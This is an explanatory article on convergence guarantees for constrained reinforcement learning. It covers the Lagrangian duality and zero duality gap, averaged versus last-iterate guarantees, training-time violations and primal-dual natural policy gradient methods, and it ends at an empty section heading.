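# Convergence guarantees for constrained reinforcement learning, and how far they hold in deep safe RL

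## The constrained decision problem and the kinds of guarantee

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise reward while keeping one or more expected costs below set limits. A wireless network might maximise throughput under a limit on transmission power, or a chatbot might be as helpful as possible under a limit on harmful replies. Researchers have proved many theorems about when algorithms for this problem converge, meaning that their output approaches the best behaviour the limits allow. These theorems provide quite different guarantees, though nearly all of the guarantees are called "convergence".

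At each step in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the current state s, picks an action a and receives a numerical reward r(s,a). It then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it learns by shifting towards actions that led to high reward. It picks actions according to its policy π, which gives each available action a probability in each state.

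A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost c(s,a) to every step and a limit b on the total. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a product and must not damage itself or hurt the people nearby. Later steps count for less: a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks each further step's reward and cost. The two totals are

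R(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

C(π) = E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + … ]

where E averages over the starting state, the agent's own randomness and that of the environment. The task is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b. A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and π* stands for the best feasible one. With several constraints, each has its own cost and its own limit.

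If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99 this maximum is 100, so exceeding the limit by 1 is a violation of one percent of the maximum. Some papers use fixed-length episodes without discounting, which changes the formulas but not the roles of the quantities.

### One decision, two actions

A problem with a single decision is enough to show most of the distinctions that matter. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the limit on expected cost is b = 0.25. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, then R(π) = p and C(π) = p. The optimal policy therefore uses the largest p the constraint allows, which is 0.25, and earns an expected reward of 0.25.

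This problem has only two deterministic policies. "Always risky" exceeds the limit by 0.75 and "always safe" earns no reward, so the best policy has to be random. The limit applies to the average cost. The optimal policy still incurs the full cost of 1 in a quarter of its episodes, which the definition of a CMDP allows.

A finite Markov decision process without constraints always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Constraints can rule out a deterministic optimum, and they can also make the best policy depend on where the agent is likely to start, which the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows with two states. In the left state, the agent can stay, with no reward or cost, or move right for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state, it receives a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Only the first step counts, and the expected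 cost must not exceed 0. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, the best policy moves right from there a quarter of the time. If that probability is two thirds, the best policy moves right half the time. The negative cost in the right state offsets the cost of moving from the left, so the best policy in the left state depends on how often the agent starts in the right state.

An optimal policy needs only modest randomness. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with M constraints some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would. With one constraint, that means randomising between two actions in at most one state. Engineers may still dislike this, and the blog post concedes that it is hard to get randomisation accepted where somebody has to account for each decision, as in autonomous driving.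 But the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomised one, and deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on all large problems.

### Gap, violation and slack

Two numbers measure how good a policy π is. The optimality gap, R(π*) − R(π), is how much less reward it earns than the best feasible policy, π*. The constraint violation is [C(π) − b]₊, where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Both are needed because a policy can earn more than π* by violating the constraint. For example, "always risky" earns 1 while π* earns 0.25, so its optimality gap is −0.75.

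Nearly every proof also assumes the Slater condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with slack ξ > 0, meaning C(π) ≤ b − ξ. In the example, "always safe" has zero cost, so ξ = 0.25. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the condition mild, since people usually know of some cautious policy that satisfies the constraint easily. That is fair for most limits, but the condition fails for a flat prohibition, where costs are never negative and the limit is 0, because no policy can have a cost below 0. A tiny slack permits a very large multiplier (the weight that many algorithms put on the cost), and the bounds get worse as the multiplier grows.

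### How fast, how good, and counted in what

A typical theorem bounds both the gap and the violation by some small ε after T updates of the policy. An asymptotic version guarantees this only in the limit of infinitely many updates, with no bound on how many a given ε requires. A finite-time version gives T as a function of ε. Ding and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks like 1/√T, so reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/ε² updates, and reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many updates. Such rates leave out constants, which can matter more than the exponent. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) list one earlier method whose number of updates grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but they note that the rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

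Guarantees also differ in what the algorithm converges to. Many older results guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, a policy that no small adjustment of its parameters improves. In terms of those parameters, the reward is not concave and the feasible set is not convex, so an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps can stop at a poor local optimum. A global guarantee rules this out by exploiting special structure in the problem. Ding and colleagues wrote that most existing theory for policy-gradient methods in CMDPs was asymptotic, local or both.

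Guarantees also differ in whether they bound the number of updates or the number of trial runs. Bounds on updates often rest on the assumption that each update uses the exact gradient, as if the agent could compute its expected reward and cost. A real agent estimates them from trial runs, and each update may need a great many. For the method of Ding and colleagues, the bound is 1/ε² updates with exact gradients and 1/ε⁴ trial runs with estimated ones.

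Comparisons of complexity across papers are easy to misread because the papers may count different things. For an algorithm that Müller and colleagues published in 2024, Lu and colleagues give a complexity of 1/ε¹⁰, counting gradient evaluations. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, give 1/ε¹⁴ for the same algorithm, counting episodes in an environment the agent must explore. Neither figure is wrong, though they differ by a factor of ten thousand at ε = 0.1.

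### Average, mixture and final policy

Training produces a series of policies π₁, π₂, …, π_T, and a theorem may be about any one of them or about none in particular. Suppose an algorithm on the two-action problem keeps repeating the cycle safe, safe, safe, risky. This example is exaggerated, but real algorithms do oscillate. Lu and colleagues ran the method of Ding and colleagues for 1,000 updates on almost the same problem, with a limit of 0.3 instead of 0.25, and its policies kept oscillating.

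An averaged guarantee bounds the mean over the series:

(1/T) Σₜ (R(π*) − R(πₜ)) ≤ ε  and  [ (1/T) Σₜ (C(πₜ) − b) ]₊ ≤ ε

The cycling algorithm passes this test with ε = 0, because its average reward and average cost are both 0.25 after every block of four policies. Yet it never produces a policy anyone would want, since three of every four earn no reward and the fourth exceeds the cost limit by 0.75.

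One way to deploy the average is a mixture policy, which means keeping all T policies, drawing one at random at the start of an episode, and following it to the end. Its expected reward and cost equal the averages, so the averaged guarantee applies to it. Lu and colleagues object that every policy from training has to be stored, and that the limit holds only in expectation over the draw, so the policy drawn may violate it badly. In the example, a quarter of draws give "always risky", which has a violation of 0.75.

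How much this matters depends on how often one draws a policy. With a fresh draw before every episode, the mixture in the example behaves like the optimal policy, which plays risky in a random quarter of the episodes. If a single draw is used for 1,000 episodes, the average cost is either 0 or 1, whereas the true optimum would average 0.25, give or take about 0.014. In longer episodes, a mixture differs from a single random policy even with fresh draws, because the mixture commits to one policy for the whole episode, while the random policy can randomize again at each step. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, point to cases where no mixture of deterministic policies reproduces a random policy's trajectories, although some mixture always matches its expected totals.

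In a small problem, the mixture can be reduced to a single policy with the same expected reward and cost. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) does this with the occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times a policy visits each state and takes each action there. These counts are averaged over all the policies in the mixture, and the new policy chooses each action in proportion to its share of the averaged visits to that state. For the cycling run, this gives the optimal policy, which takes the risky action a quarter of the time. But the method needs counts for every state, which is infeasible when the states are camera images or sentences.

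Averaging the parameters of several policies can produce a policy that breaks the cost limit, even when the policies' average cost is within it. Suppose a policy has one parameter θ and plays risky with probability 1/(1+e^(−θ)). If four policies have θ = −3 and a fifth has θ = 20, their average cost is about 0.24, within the limit. But the average of their parameters is 1.6, and a policy with θ = 1.6 plays risky 83% of the time. Tran and colleagues show more generally that averaging the parameters of log-linear policies, which score actions by a weighted sum of fixed features, gives another log-linear policy, but the mixture's guarantee does not carry over to it.

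A last-iterate guarantee directly bounds the gap and violation of π_T. It is harder to prove, but most users need it because they deploy one policy, usually the last. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) states that for the usual algorithms there is in general no reason to expect the last policy to be near the optimum, even when the average converges.

### Violations during training

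Where the agent learns in the real world, the policies along the way matter as well. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up their violations. Weak violation is the plain sum Σₜ (C(πₜ) − b), in which an overly cautious episode cancels a dangerous one. Strong violation is Σₜ [C(πₜ) − b]₊, which counts only the excesses. One block of the cycling run looks like this:

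| Episode | Action | Cost minus limit | Excess only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | safe | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | safe | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | risky | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 0 (weak) | 0.75 (strong) |

After 1,000 episodes the weak violation is still 0 and the strong violation is 187.5. A bound on the strong sum implies a bound on the weak sum, but not the reverse. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives automated anaesthesia as a case where only the strong sum makes sense, because a few serious overshoots can do harm that no amount of later caution can undo.

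Theorems of this type usually show that the sum is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode tends to zero. Even the strong version allows bad policies as long as they become rare, and the last policy may be one of them. Tran and colleagues note that a sublinear strong sum, called sublinear strong regret, gives a guarantee for the uniform mixture of the policies but not directly for the final one.

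A stricter guarantee requires every policy during training to be feasible, or nearly so. Achiam and colleagues aim for this by bounding the constraint violation at each update. The agent then needs a feasible policy to start from, whereas the Slater condition requires only that one exist, even if it is unknown. Whether the stricter guarantee is worth pursuing depends on where training happens. An agent that breaks the limit in a simulator harms nobody, so a guarantee for the final policy may be all its users need. A robot arm that breaks the limit while training on a factory floor could injure someone.

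The word "safe" does not specify which of these guarantees a theorem provides. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes its algorithm as provably safe while exploring. It guarantees a sublinear bound on strong violation, which Zuo and colleagues list as growing with the square root of the number of episodes, and the algorithm needs a strictly feasible policy from the outset. This is much better than a weak bound, but it still allows the total violation to keep growing for as long as the agent learns.

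## Lagrangian duality in constrained decision problems

Many algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning do not enforce the limit directly. They charge the agent a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of cost and adjust the price until the agent's cost comes out at the limit. The price is the multiplier, and it turns the constrained problem into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − b)

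For a fixed λ, maximising L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r(s,a) − λ c(s,a). The maximum value of L is the dual function, D(λ) = max_π L(π, λ).

D(λ) is never below R(π*). The best feasible policy π* has C(π*) ≤ b, so the penalty term cannot lower its score, and L(π*, λ) ≥ R(π*). Every multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on the return of any feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest bound, and the difference between that bound and R(π*) is the duality gap. Minimising D is easy in principle, because D is convex in λ and has only one variable per constraint. But the answer is useful only if the gap is small, and there is usually no reason to expect a small gap when the problem is non-convex.

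### From policies to visit counts

In constrained reinforcement learning, the reward may not be concave in the policy parameters, and the feasible set may not be convex. Suppose an agent presses a button in a first room with probability p. Pressing takes it to a second room, where it presses another button with probability q and earns a reward of 1 if it does. Its expected discounted reward is R = γpq. A policy that never presses earns 0 and one that always presses earns γ, so they average γ/2, but the policy halfway between them (p = q = ½) earns only γ/4. The reward is therefore not concave. If the second press instead carries a cost and the limit on expected cost is 0, the policies (p, q) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both feasible, but the policy halfway between them is not, so the feasible set is not convex. Ding and colleagues use a small CMDP of their own to prove that both problems can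 occur.

The difficulty disappears if one describes the policy by its occupancy measure ν(s,a), the discounted visit counts from the previous section. Reward and cost are plain weighted sums of these counts:

R(π) = Σ r(s,a) ν(s,a)  and  C(π) = Σ c(s,a) ν(s,a)

Not every table of non-negative numbers is a possible set of counts. The visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. With ρ(s) for the probability of starting in s and P(s|s′,a′) for the probability of moving there, this means

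Σₐ ν(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) ν(s′,a′)  for every state s.

Any non-negative solution ν of the balance equations corresponds to a policy that, in each state, chooses each action with probability equal to its share of the visits to that state. The objective, the cost limit and the balance equations are all linear in ν, so the problem is a linear program.

In the button example, averaging the counts of "never press" and "always press" gives a policy that presses half the time in the first room (p = ½) and always presses in the second (q = 1). This policy earns γ/2, exactly the average of the two original policies' returns, whereas averaging their probabilities earned only half as much.

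### Why the gap is zero

With finitely many states and actions, the duality gap is zero by the standard duality theorem for linear programs. Ding and colleagues treat this as a known result and credit Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook, among others. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is also zero for continuous states and actions, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and the Slater condition holds.

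Their proof uses the way the best attainable reward changes with the cost limit. The perturbation function v(β) is the highest expected reward among policies with expected cost at most β, so v(b) = R(π*). In the two-action problem of the previous section, where the risky action has reward and cost 1 and the safe action has reward and cost 0, v(β) = β for limits between 0 and 1.

The first step is to show that v is concave. Take two limits β₁ and β₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂ and occupancy measures ν₁ and ν₂, and a weight w between 0 and 1. Vivek Borkar proved in 1988 that the set of occupancy measures is convex, so wν₁ + (1−w)ν₂ is also the occupancy measure of some policy. By linearity, this policy has an expected cost of at most wβ₁ + (1−w)β₂ and earns w v(β₁) + (1−w) v(β₂). The best policy for the averaged limit earns at least as much, so v is concave. If no policy can meet one of the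 two limits, v is −∞ there and the inequality holds trivially.

The second step uses a general theorem of convex analysis, which has a simple picture behind it. A concave curve lies on or below a straight line that touches it at b. Call the line's slope λ*. It cannot be negative, because a looser limit never lowers the best reward. So v(β) ≤ v(b) + λ*(β − b) for every β. Any policy π earns at most v(C(π)), and therefore

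R(π) − λ*(C(π) − b) ≤ R(π*).

The left side is L(π, λ*), so D(λ*) ≤ R(π*). Since D is never lower than R(π*), D(λ*) = R(π*) and the duality gap is zero.

The Slater condition keeps the touching line from being vertical. Suppose the actions are the numbers x from 0 to 1, with reward x and cost x², and the limit is 0. The only feasible choice is x = 0, with reward 0, so the Slater condition fails. For λ ≥ ½ the dual function is 1/(4λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, so no finite multiplier is optimal. Finite problems have an optimal multiplier even without the Slater condition, because their v consists of straight segments. If the limit in the two-action problem is 0, then D(λ) = max(1−λ, 0), so the gap is zero, but every λ ≥ 1 is optimal and the optimal multipliers have no upper bound.

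A convex set of occupancy measures is sufficient for a zero duality gap, but not necessary. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) studied long-run averages instead of discounted totals, in finite problems where the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Stationary policies, whose action probabilities do not change over time, can then have a non-convex set of occupancy measures. However, this set is a convex polytope missing only some boundary points, none of them corners. That is enough to recover the linear-programming argument, so the gap is zero whenever the problem is feasible. They leave open whether this extends to problems where the agent can get trapped in one of several separate regions.

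### How large the multiplier can be

The slope λ* is the extra reward per unit of cost that a slightly looser limit would allow. It also bounds the gain from breaking the limit. By the last inequality, a policy's reward can exceed that of π* by at most λ* times the policy's violation. "Always risky" reaches this bound in the two-action problem, where λ* is 1. Its reward is 0.75 higher than that of π*, and its violation is 0.75.

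The Slater condition bounds λ* itself. Let π̄ be any policy with slack ξ, so that C(π̄) ≤ b − ξ. As Ding and colleagues show, zero gap gives

R(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ L(π̄, λ*) ≥ R(π̄) + λ*ξ,  and so  λ* ≤ (R(π*) − R(π̄)) / ξ.

For "always safe" the bound is (0.25 − 0)/0.25 = 1, which is exactly λ*.

Because R(π*) and usually R(π̄) are unknown, proofs replace their difference with its largest possible value, which is 1/(1−γ) for step rewards between 0 and 1. Ding and colleagues let their algorithm search multipliers up to 2/((1−γ)ξ), or 200 when γ = 0.99 and the slack ξ is 1. The factor of 2 extends the range beyond λ*, which makes it possible to derive a bound on the violation from a bound on the Lagrangian. This would not work with a multiplier of exactly λ*, because the reward gained by violating the constraint may then fully offset the penalty.

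A large multiplier magnifies any error in the estimated cost, so a mistake of 0.1 in C shifts the Lagrangian by 20 when λ is 200. It also weakens convergence guarantees. In the convergence theorem of Ding and colleagues, the bound on average violation grows like 1/ξ as the slack ξ shrinks, so halving a small slack quadruples the number of updates needed for a given accuracy. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) allows no violation in the result, and its sample requirement grows like 1/ξ², so a slack ten times smaller requires a hundred times more samples.

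These bounds can be very loose. Lowering the limit in the two-action problem to 0.01 reduces the largest slack to 0.01 but leaves λ* at 1. Replacing R(π*) − R(π̄) with its maximum of 1 then gives a bound of 100 on λ*.

### The right multiplier need not give the right policy

In the two-action problem with the limit back at 0.25, a policy that plays risky with probability p has L = (1−λ)p + 0.25λ. The dual function is therefore

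D(λ) = max(1−λ, 0) + 0.25λ.

Below λ = 1 the maximiser is "always risky" and D falls with slope −0.75. Above λ = 1 it is "always safe" and D rises with slope 0.25. The minimum is therefore at λ = 1, where D = 0.25 = R(π*), as the theorem states. But at λ = 1 the Lagrangian is 0.25 for every p, so every policy maximises it, including "always risky", and knowing the optimal multiplier gives the optimal value without narrowing down the optimal policy.

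Maximising the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ* can give a wrong policy whenever the best feasible policy has to be random. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, though other policies may do so too. For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian describes an unconstrained problem, so in a finite setting some deterministic policy maximises it. If no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, the deterministic maximiser at λ* is wrong. *ReLOAD* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the hope of solving a CMDP by fixing the best weights, and notes an exception for extreme limits, where one of the rewards dominates the problem.

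Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that patrols three places. From the base, it must move to site 1 or site 2, and from a site it can stay or return to base. It should spend as much time as possible at the base, but at least a third of its time at each site. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability achieves this, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose instead that the agent earns 1 for each step at the base and fixed weights λ₁ and λ₂ for steps at the sites. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the sites. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, it stays at that site forever. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same reward. No choice of weights singles out a policy that meets the requirements.

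The zero-gap paper, by the same four researchers, had described the constrained and weighted problems as equivalent. The later example narrows that claim by showing that the two problems can have different solutions even though their optimal values are the same.

One way to break the tie is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness and makes the maximiser unique. Lu and colleagues use it for this reason, as discussed in the section on guarantees for the final policy.

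### Putting the multiplier into the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policies will not settle down. They treat λ as part of what the agent observes and train one policy π(s, λ) to maximise the Lagrangian for every multiplier in a range. After training, the agent keeps adjusting the multiplier as it acts. After each block of T₀ steps it sets

λ ← [ λ + η × (average cost over the block − limit) ]₊

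with a step size η, and carries on with the policy for the new λ.

Suppose the agent faces the two-action problem repeatedly, with T₀ = 1, η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0. Each risky choice raises λ by 0.075 and each safe choice lowers it by 0.025. The agent plays risky 14 times in a row before λ passes 1, and from then on it takes one risky action for every three safe ones. This same cycle made the last policy useless in the previous section, but here it is the intended behaviour because the agent keeps running the rule that produces it.

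Unless the multiplier λ has hit zero along the way, λ/η is the total excess cost so far. In the example this total stays around 10, so the agent never makes up for its early excess, though the average excess per decision tends to zero. A smaller η leaves a larger initial excess but brings the reward closer to optimal, because the theorem guarantees a long-run expected reward within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far a single step's cost can be from the limit. It also guarantees, with probability one, that the long-run average cost stays within the limit. The theorem requires a strictly feasible policy, exact maximisation of the Lagrangian and unbiased cost measurements in each block.

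In simulation, the researchers gave an agent four regions of a square to monitor for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. On the three-place patrol, they also tested a standard primal-dual method, which learns the policy and the multiplier together. Its multiplier crossed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but its policy switched only at about 390,000 because it had to relearn how to act at the new multiplier value. The augmented policy has already learned this, so it switches at once and its temporary violations are smaller.

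The guarantee covers a single infinite trajectory and doesn't require any individual policy used along it to be good. That suits a patrol robot or a network controller with a limit on average power. The guarantee is of little use when each episode involves a different person, because the first 14 people in the example would all get the risky action.

### Policies with limited parameters

The linear program has one unknown for every state-action pair, so practical systems instead use a policy with parameters θ, such as a neural network, which can represent only some of the possible policies. The occupancy measures of the policies it can represent need not form a convex set, so the proof above no longer applies.

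Paternain and colleagues show that a rich enough class loses little. They call a class ε-universal if, for any policy, it contains one whose action probabilities differ by at most ε in every state, adding up the absolute differences over actions. Let D_θ(λ) be the dual function restricted to the class, and let B_r and B_c bound the size of a single step's reward and cost. Then their theorem states that

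R(π*) − (B_r + λ_ε B_c) ε/(1−γ) ≤ min D_θ(λ) ≤ R(π*),

where λ_ε is the optimal multiplier after tightening the limit by B_c ε/(1−γ). That factor is right for totals rescaled by 1−γ. For plain discounted sums such as R and C, the paper's own lemma on occupancy measures gives ε/(1−γ)² in both places.

The difference matters at long horizons. With γ = 0.99, λ_ε = 1 and rewards and costs of at most 1, an ε of 0.01 gives a possible loss of 200, twice the largest total reward. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, ε would have to be 0.00005. If the limit leaves no room for the tightening, λ_ε is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), which reuses the theorem, explicitly assumes that the parametrised problem is feasible. Paternain and colleagues also concede that most policy classes in use are not universal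 in this sense, because the network outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a fixed type of distribution. For example, a single bell curve cannot represent swerving left or right with equal probability and never going straight.

A small gap also does not show how to find the policy. The accompanying algorithm lowers D_θ step by step, and its convergence proof assumes that for every multiplier some reinforcement learning method maximises the Lagrangian to within a fixed error δ. This maximisation is much of the difficulty, since L is not concave in θ. Ding and colleagues object that the proof relies on an oracle for a non-convex problem and does not establish global convergence. Even with the oracle, the theorem bounds only the dual value, not the reward or cost of any policy. In the two-action problem, an algorithm could reach λ = 1 and D = 0.25 exactly and still return "always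 risky".

In the paper's experiment, an agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99 percent probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the inner maximisation exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. When a single policy-gradient step replaced the algorithm, the gap shrank more slowly. Grouping grid cells, which makes the policy class coarser, widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful route.

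### Where the gap is positive

The proof that the duality gap is zero requires reward and cost to be linear in the same occupancy measure, and some natural safety requirements don't meet this condition. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost the agent may incur at any point, instead of the total cost, and proves that the gap can then be positive even when the Slater condition holds.

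Uncertainty about the environment can have the same effect. In robust constrained reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities are known only to lie within some range, and the policy must do well and meet the limit in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states. The agent earns 1 for each step in the home state. One action keeps it there, while the other keeps it there with probability p and otherwise sends it to the away state for one step. The agent must make a minimum discounted number of visits to the away state, which is a cost limit if each visit has a cost of −1. The probability p is known only to lie between 0.25 and 0.75.

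If p were known, each visit away would reduce the reward by exactly one unit, and the best reward would fall linearly as the requirement rose. With p unknown, the worst case for the reward is p = 0.25, which sends the agent away often, and the worst case for the constraint is p = 0.75, which rarely does. No single occupancy measure describes both. The best reward then falls below the straight line between its endpoints, so v is no longer concave. The paper's numerical example requires one discounted visit, but no policy can guarantee more than 0.22. With γ = 0.5 and a requirement of 0.1 visits, however, the paper's formulas give a best guaranteed reward of 1.727 and a dual value of 1.755, a gap of about 0.027.

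The gap closes if the agent chooses at random, at the start of each episode, between always using the second action, with probability 0.45, and never using it. Its worst-case expected reward is then 1.755, and it still meets the requirement. Ma and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues recovered duality this way in 2024, by allowing a random draw among deterministic policies before each episode. When the dynamics are known, such a draw gains nothing over a single stochastic policy, but in the robust problem the two are not equivalent. Ma and colleagues also caution that a positive gap does not prove that primal-dual algorithms fail to converge on robust problems, although it does remove the usual argument that they converge.

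## Primal-dual policy gradient and guarantees for the average policy

A zero duality gap means that some multiplier gives the optimal value of the constrained problem, but the agent still has to find that multiplier and a good policy. A primal-dual method searches for both at once by alternating small improvements to the policy with small adjustments to the multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost. This is difficult because a change to either one changes what the other should be.

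### Updates on separate time scales

The oldest proofs cover algorithms that change the multiplier so slowly that the policy has almost finished adapting before the multiplier moves noticeably. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) analysed one such algorithm, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned estimate of future reward and cost. According to *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023), Borkar's analysis covered long-run average costs and look-up tables.

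All the step sizes shrink over time, but at different rates. At update t they might be 1/t^0.6 for the critic, 1/t^0.8 for the policy and 1/t for the multiplier, so the ratio of each to the one before tends to zero. *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (2014) splits the resulting proof into three steps:

1. While the critic learns, the policy and the multiplier hardly move. The proof treats them as constants and shows that the critic converges.
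2. While the policy learns, the critic is already accurate and the multiplier is still nearly constant. The policy therefore climbs the Lagrangian until it reaches a resting point.
3. While the multiplier moves, the policy stays close to π_λ, its resting point for the current λ. The multiplier then follows dλ/dt = C(π_λ) − b, kept at or above zero.

The third equation moves the multiplier in the right direction because of the envelope theorem, a result from mathematical economics that Borkar also used. When π_λ maximises the Lagrangian, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian's value, so the slope of the dual function D at λ is b − C(π_λ). The update therefore moves λ in the direction that decreases D, which is convex.

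These results are strong in one respect, because the policy and the multiplier themselves converge, not just their averages. But they don't bound the number of updates needed, and the point reached may be poor. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014), which limits the average cost of the worst episodes, proves convergence only to a local saddle point, where no small change to the policy improves the Lagrangian. Ding and colleagues describe the guarantees for two well-known later methods, by Chow and colleagues (2017) and Tessler and colleagues (2019), as asymptotic and local too. The separation of speeds also develops slowly. With the step sizes above, the multiplier's steps are only about 16 times smaller than the policy's after a million updates.

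Some of these proofs need a further assumption that rules out simple problems. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) assumes that each multiplier has exactly one resting policy, which varies continuously with the multiplier. This assumption fails in the earlier two-action problem with a limit of 0.25, because the best policy jumps from "always risky" to "always safe" at the optimal multiplier, λ = 1. If the policy class contains every policy, uniqueness fails in any finite problem where every optimal policy is random, because some deterministic policy also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*.

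### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), gave up the separate time scales and proved a global guarantee with an explicit rate. Their method, NPG-PD, keeps both step sizes fixed throughout a run. With α as the step size of the policy and η as that of the multiplier, one update is

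θ ← θ + α F⁺ ∇L(π_θ, λ)

λ ← λ + η (C(π_θ) − b), clipped to the range from 0 to 2/((1−γ)ξ)

Both lines use the policy and multiplier from before the update. ∇L is the ordinary gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the policy parameters θ. The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly each parameter changes the action probabilities. Multiplying ∇L by the pseudo-inverse F⁺ gives the natural gradient.

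The effect is easiest to see for a tabular softmax policy, which has a parameter θ(s,a) for every state and action and picks action a with probability proportional to e^θ(s,a). Let A(s,a) be the advantage of the action, meaning how much better the agent does, in reward minus λ times cost, by taking a once in state s and then following its policy than by following its policy from the start. The ordinary gradient multiplies this advantage by how often the agent visits s and by how often it picks a there. It therefore changes the policy very little in rarely visited states, and it is slow to revive an action that the policy has almost abandoned. The matrix F⁺ cancels both factors and leaves

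θ(s,a) ← θ(s,a) + α A(s,a)/(1−γ).

The update multiplies each probability π(a|s) by exp(α A(s,a)/(1−γ)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the multiplicative weights rule from online learning. In the two-action problem, each update multiplies the odds of the risky action by exp(α(1−λ)). With α = 2 ln 2 and λ = 0, even odds become 4 to 1, so the probability of the risky action rises from 50% to 80%. The odds stay the same when λ = 1 and fall when λ > 1.

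For exact gradients, tabular softmax policies, and step rewards and costs between 0 and 1, Ding and colleagues prove the following. Suppose the Slater condition holds with slack ξ, α is twice the natural logarithm of the number of actions, and η = 2(1−γ)/√T. Then after T updates

(1/T) Σₜ (R(π*) − R(πₜ)) ≤ 7 / ((1−γ)² √T)

[ (1/T) Σₜ (C(πₜ) − b) ]₊ ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1−γ)² √T)

Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. But their bound for the ordinary gradient, with the action probabilities themselves as parameters, grows with both numbers and shrinks only like 1/T^(1/4). It also requires a starting policy that earns at least as much reward as π*. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) obtains a rate of 1/T^(1/3) with ordinary gradients for a broader class of problems. The rate improves to 1/√T if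 the objective is strongly concave in the visit counts, but an ordinary reward doesn't meet this condition. Reducing the error tenfold thus takes 100 times as many updates with NPG-PD, 1,000 times as many under the 1/T^(1/3) rate, and 10,000 times as many under the 1/T^(1/4) rate.

Only the number of updates is independent of the number of states. Each update still needs an exact advantage for every state and action, which takes more computation in a larger problem. The user must also fix T in advance, because η depends on it, and must know a valid value for ξ to set the clipping range.

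### How the proof works

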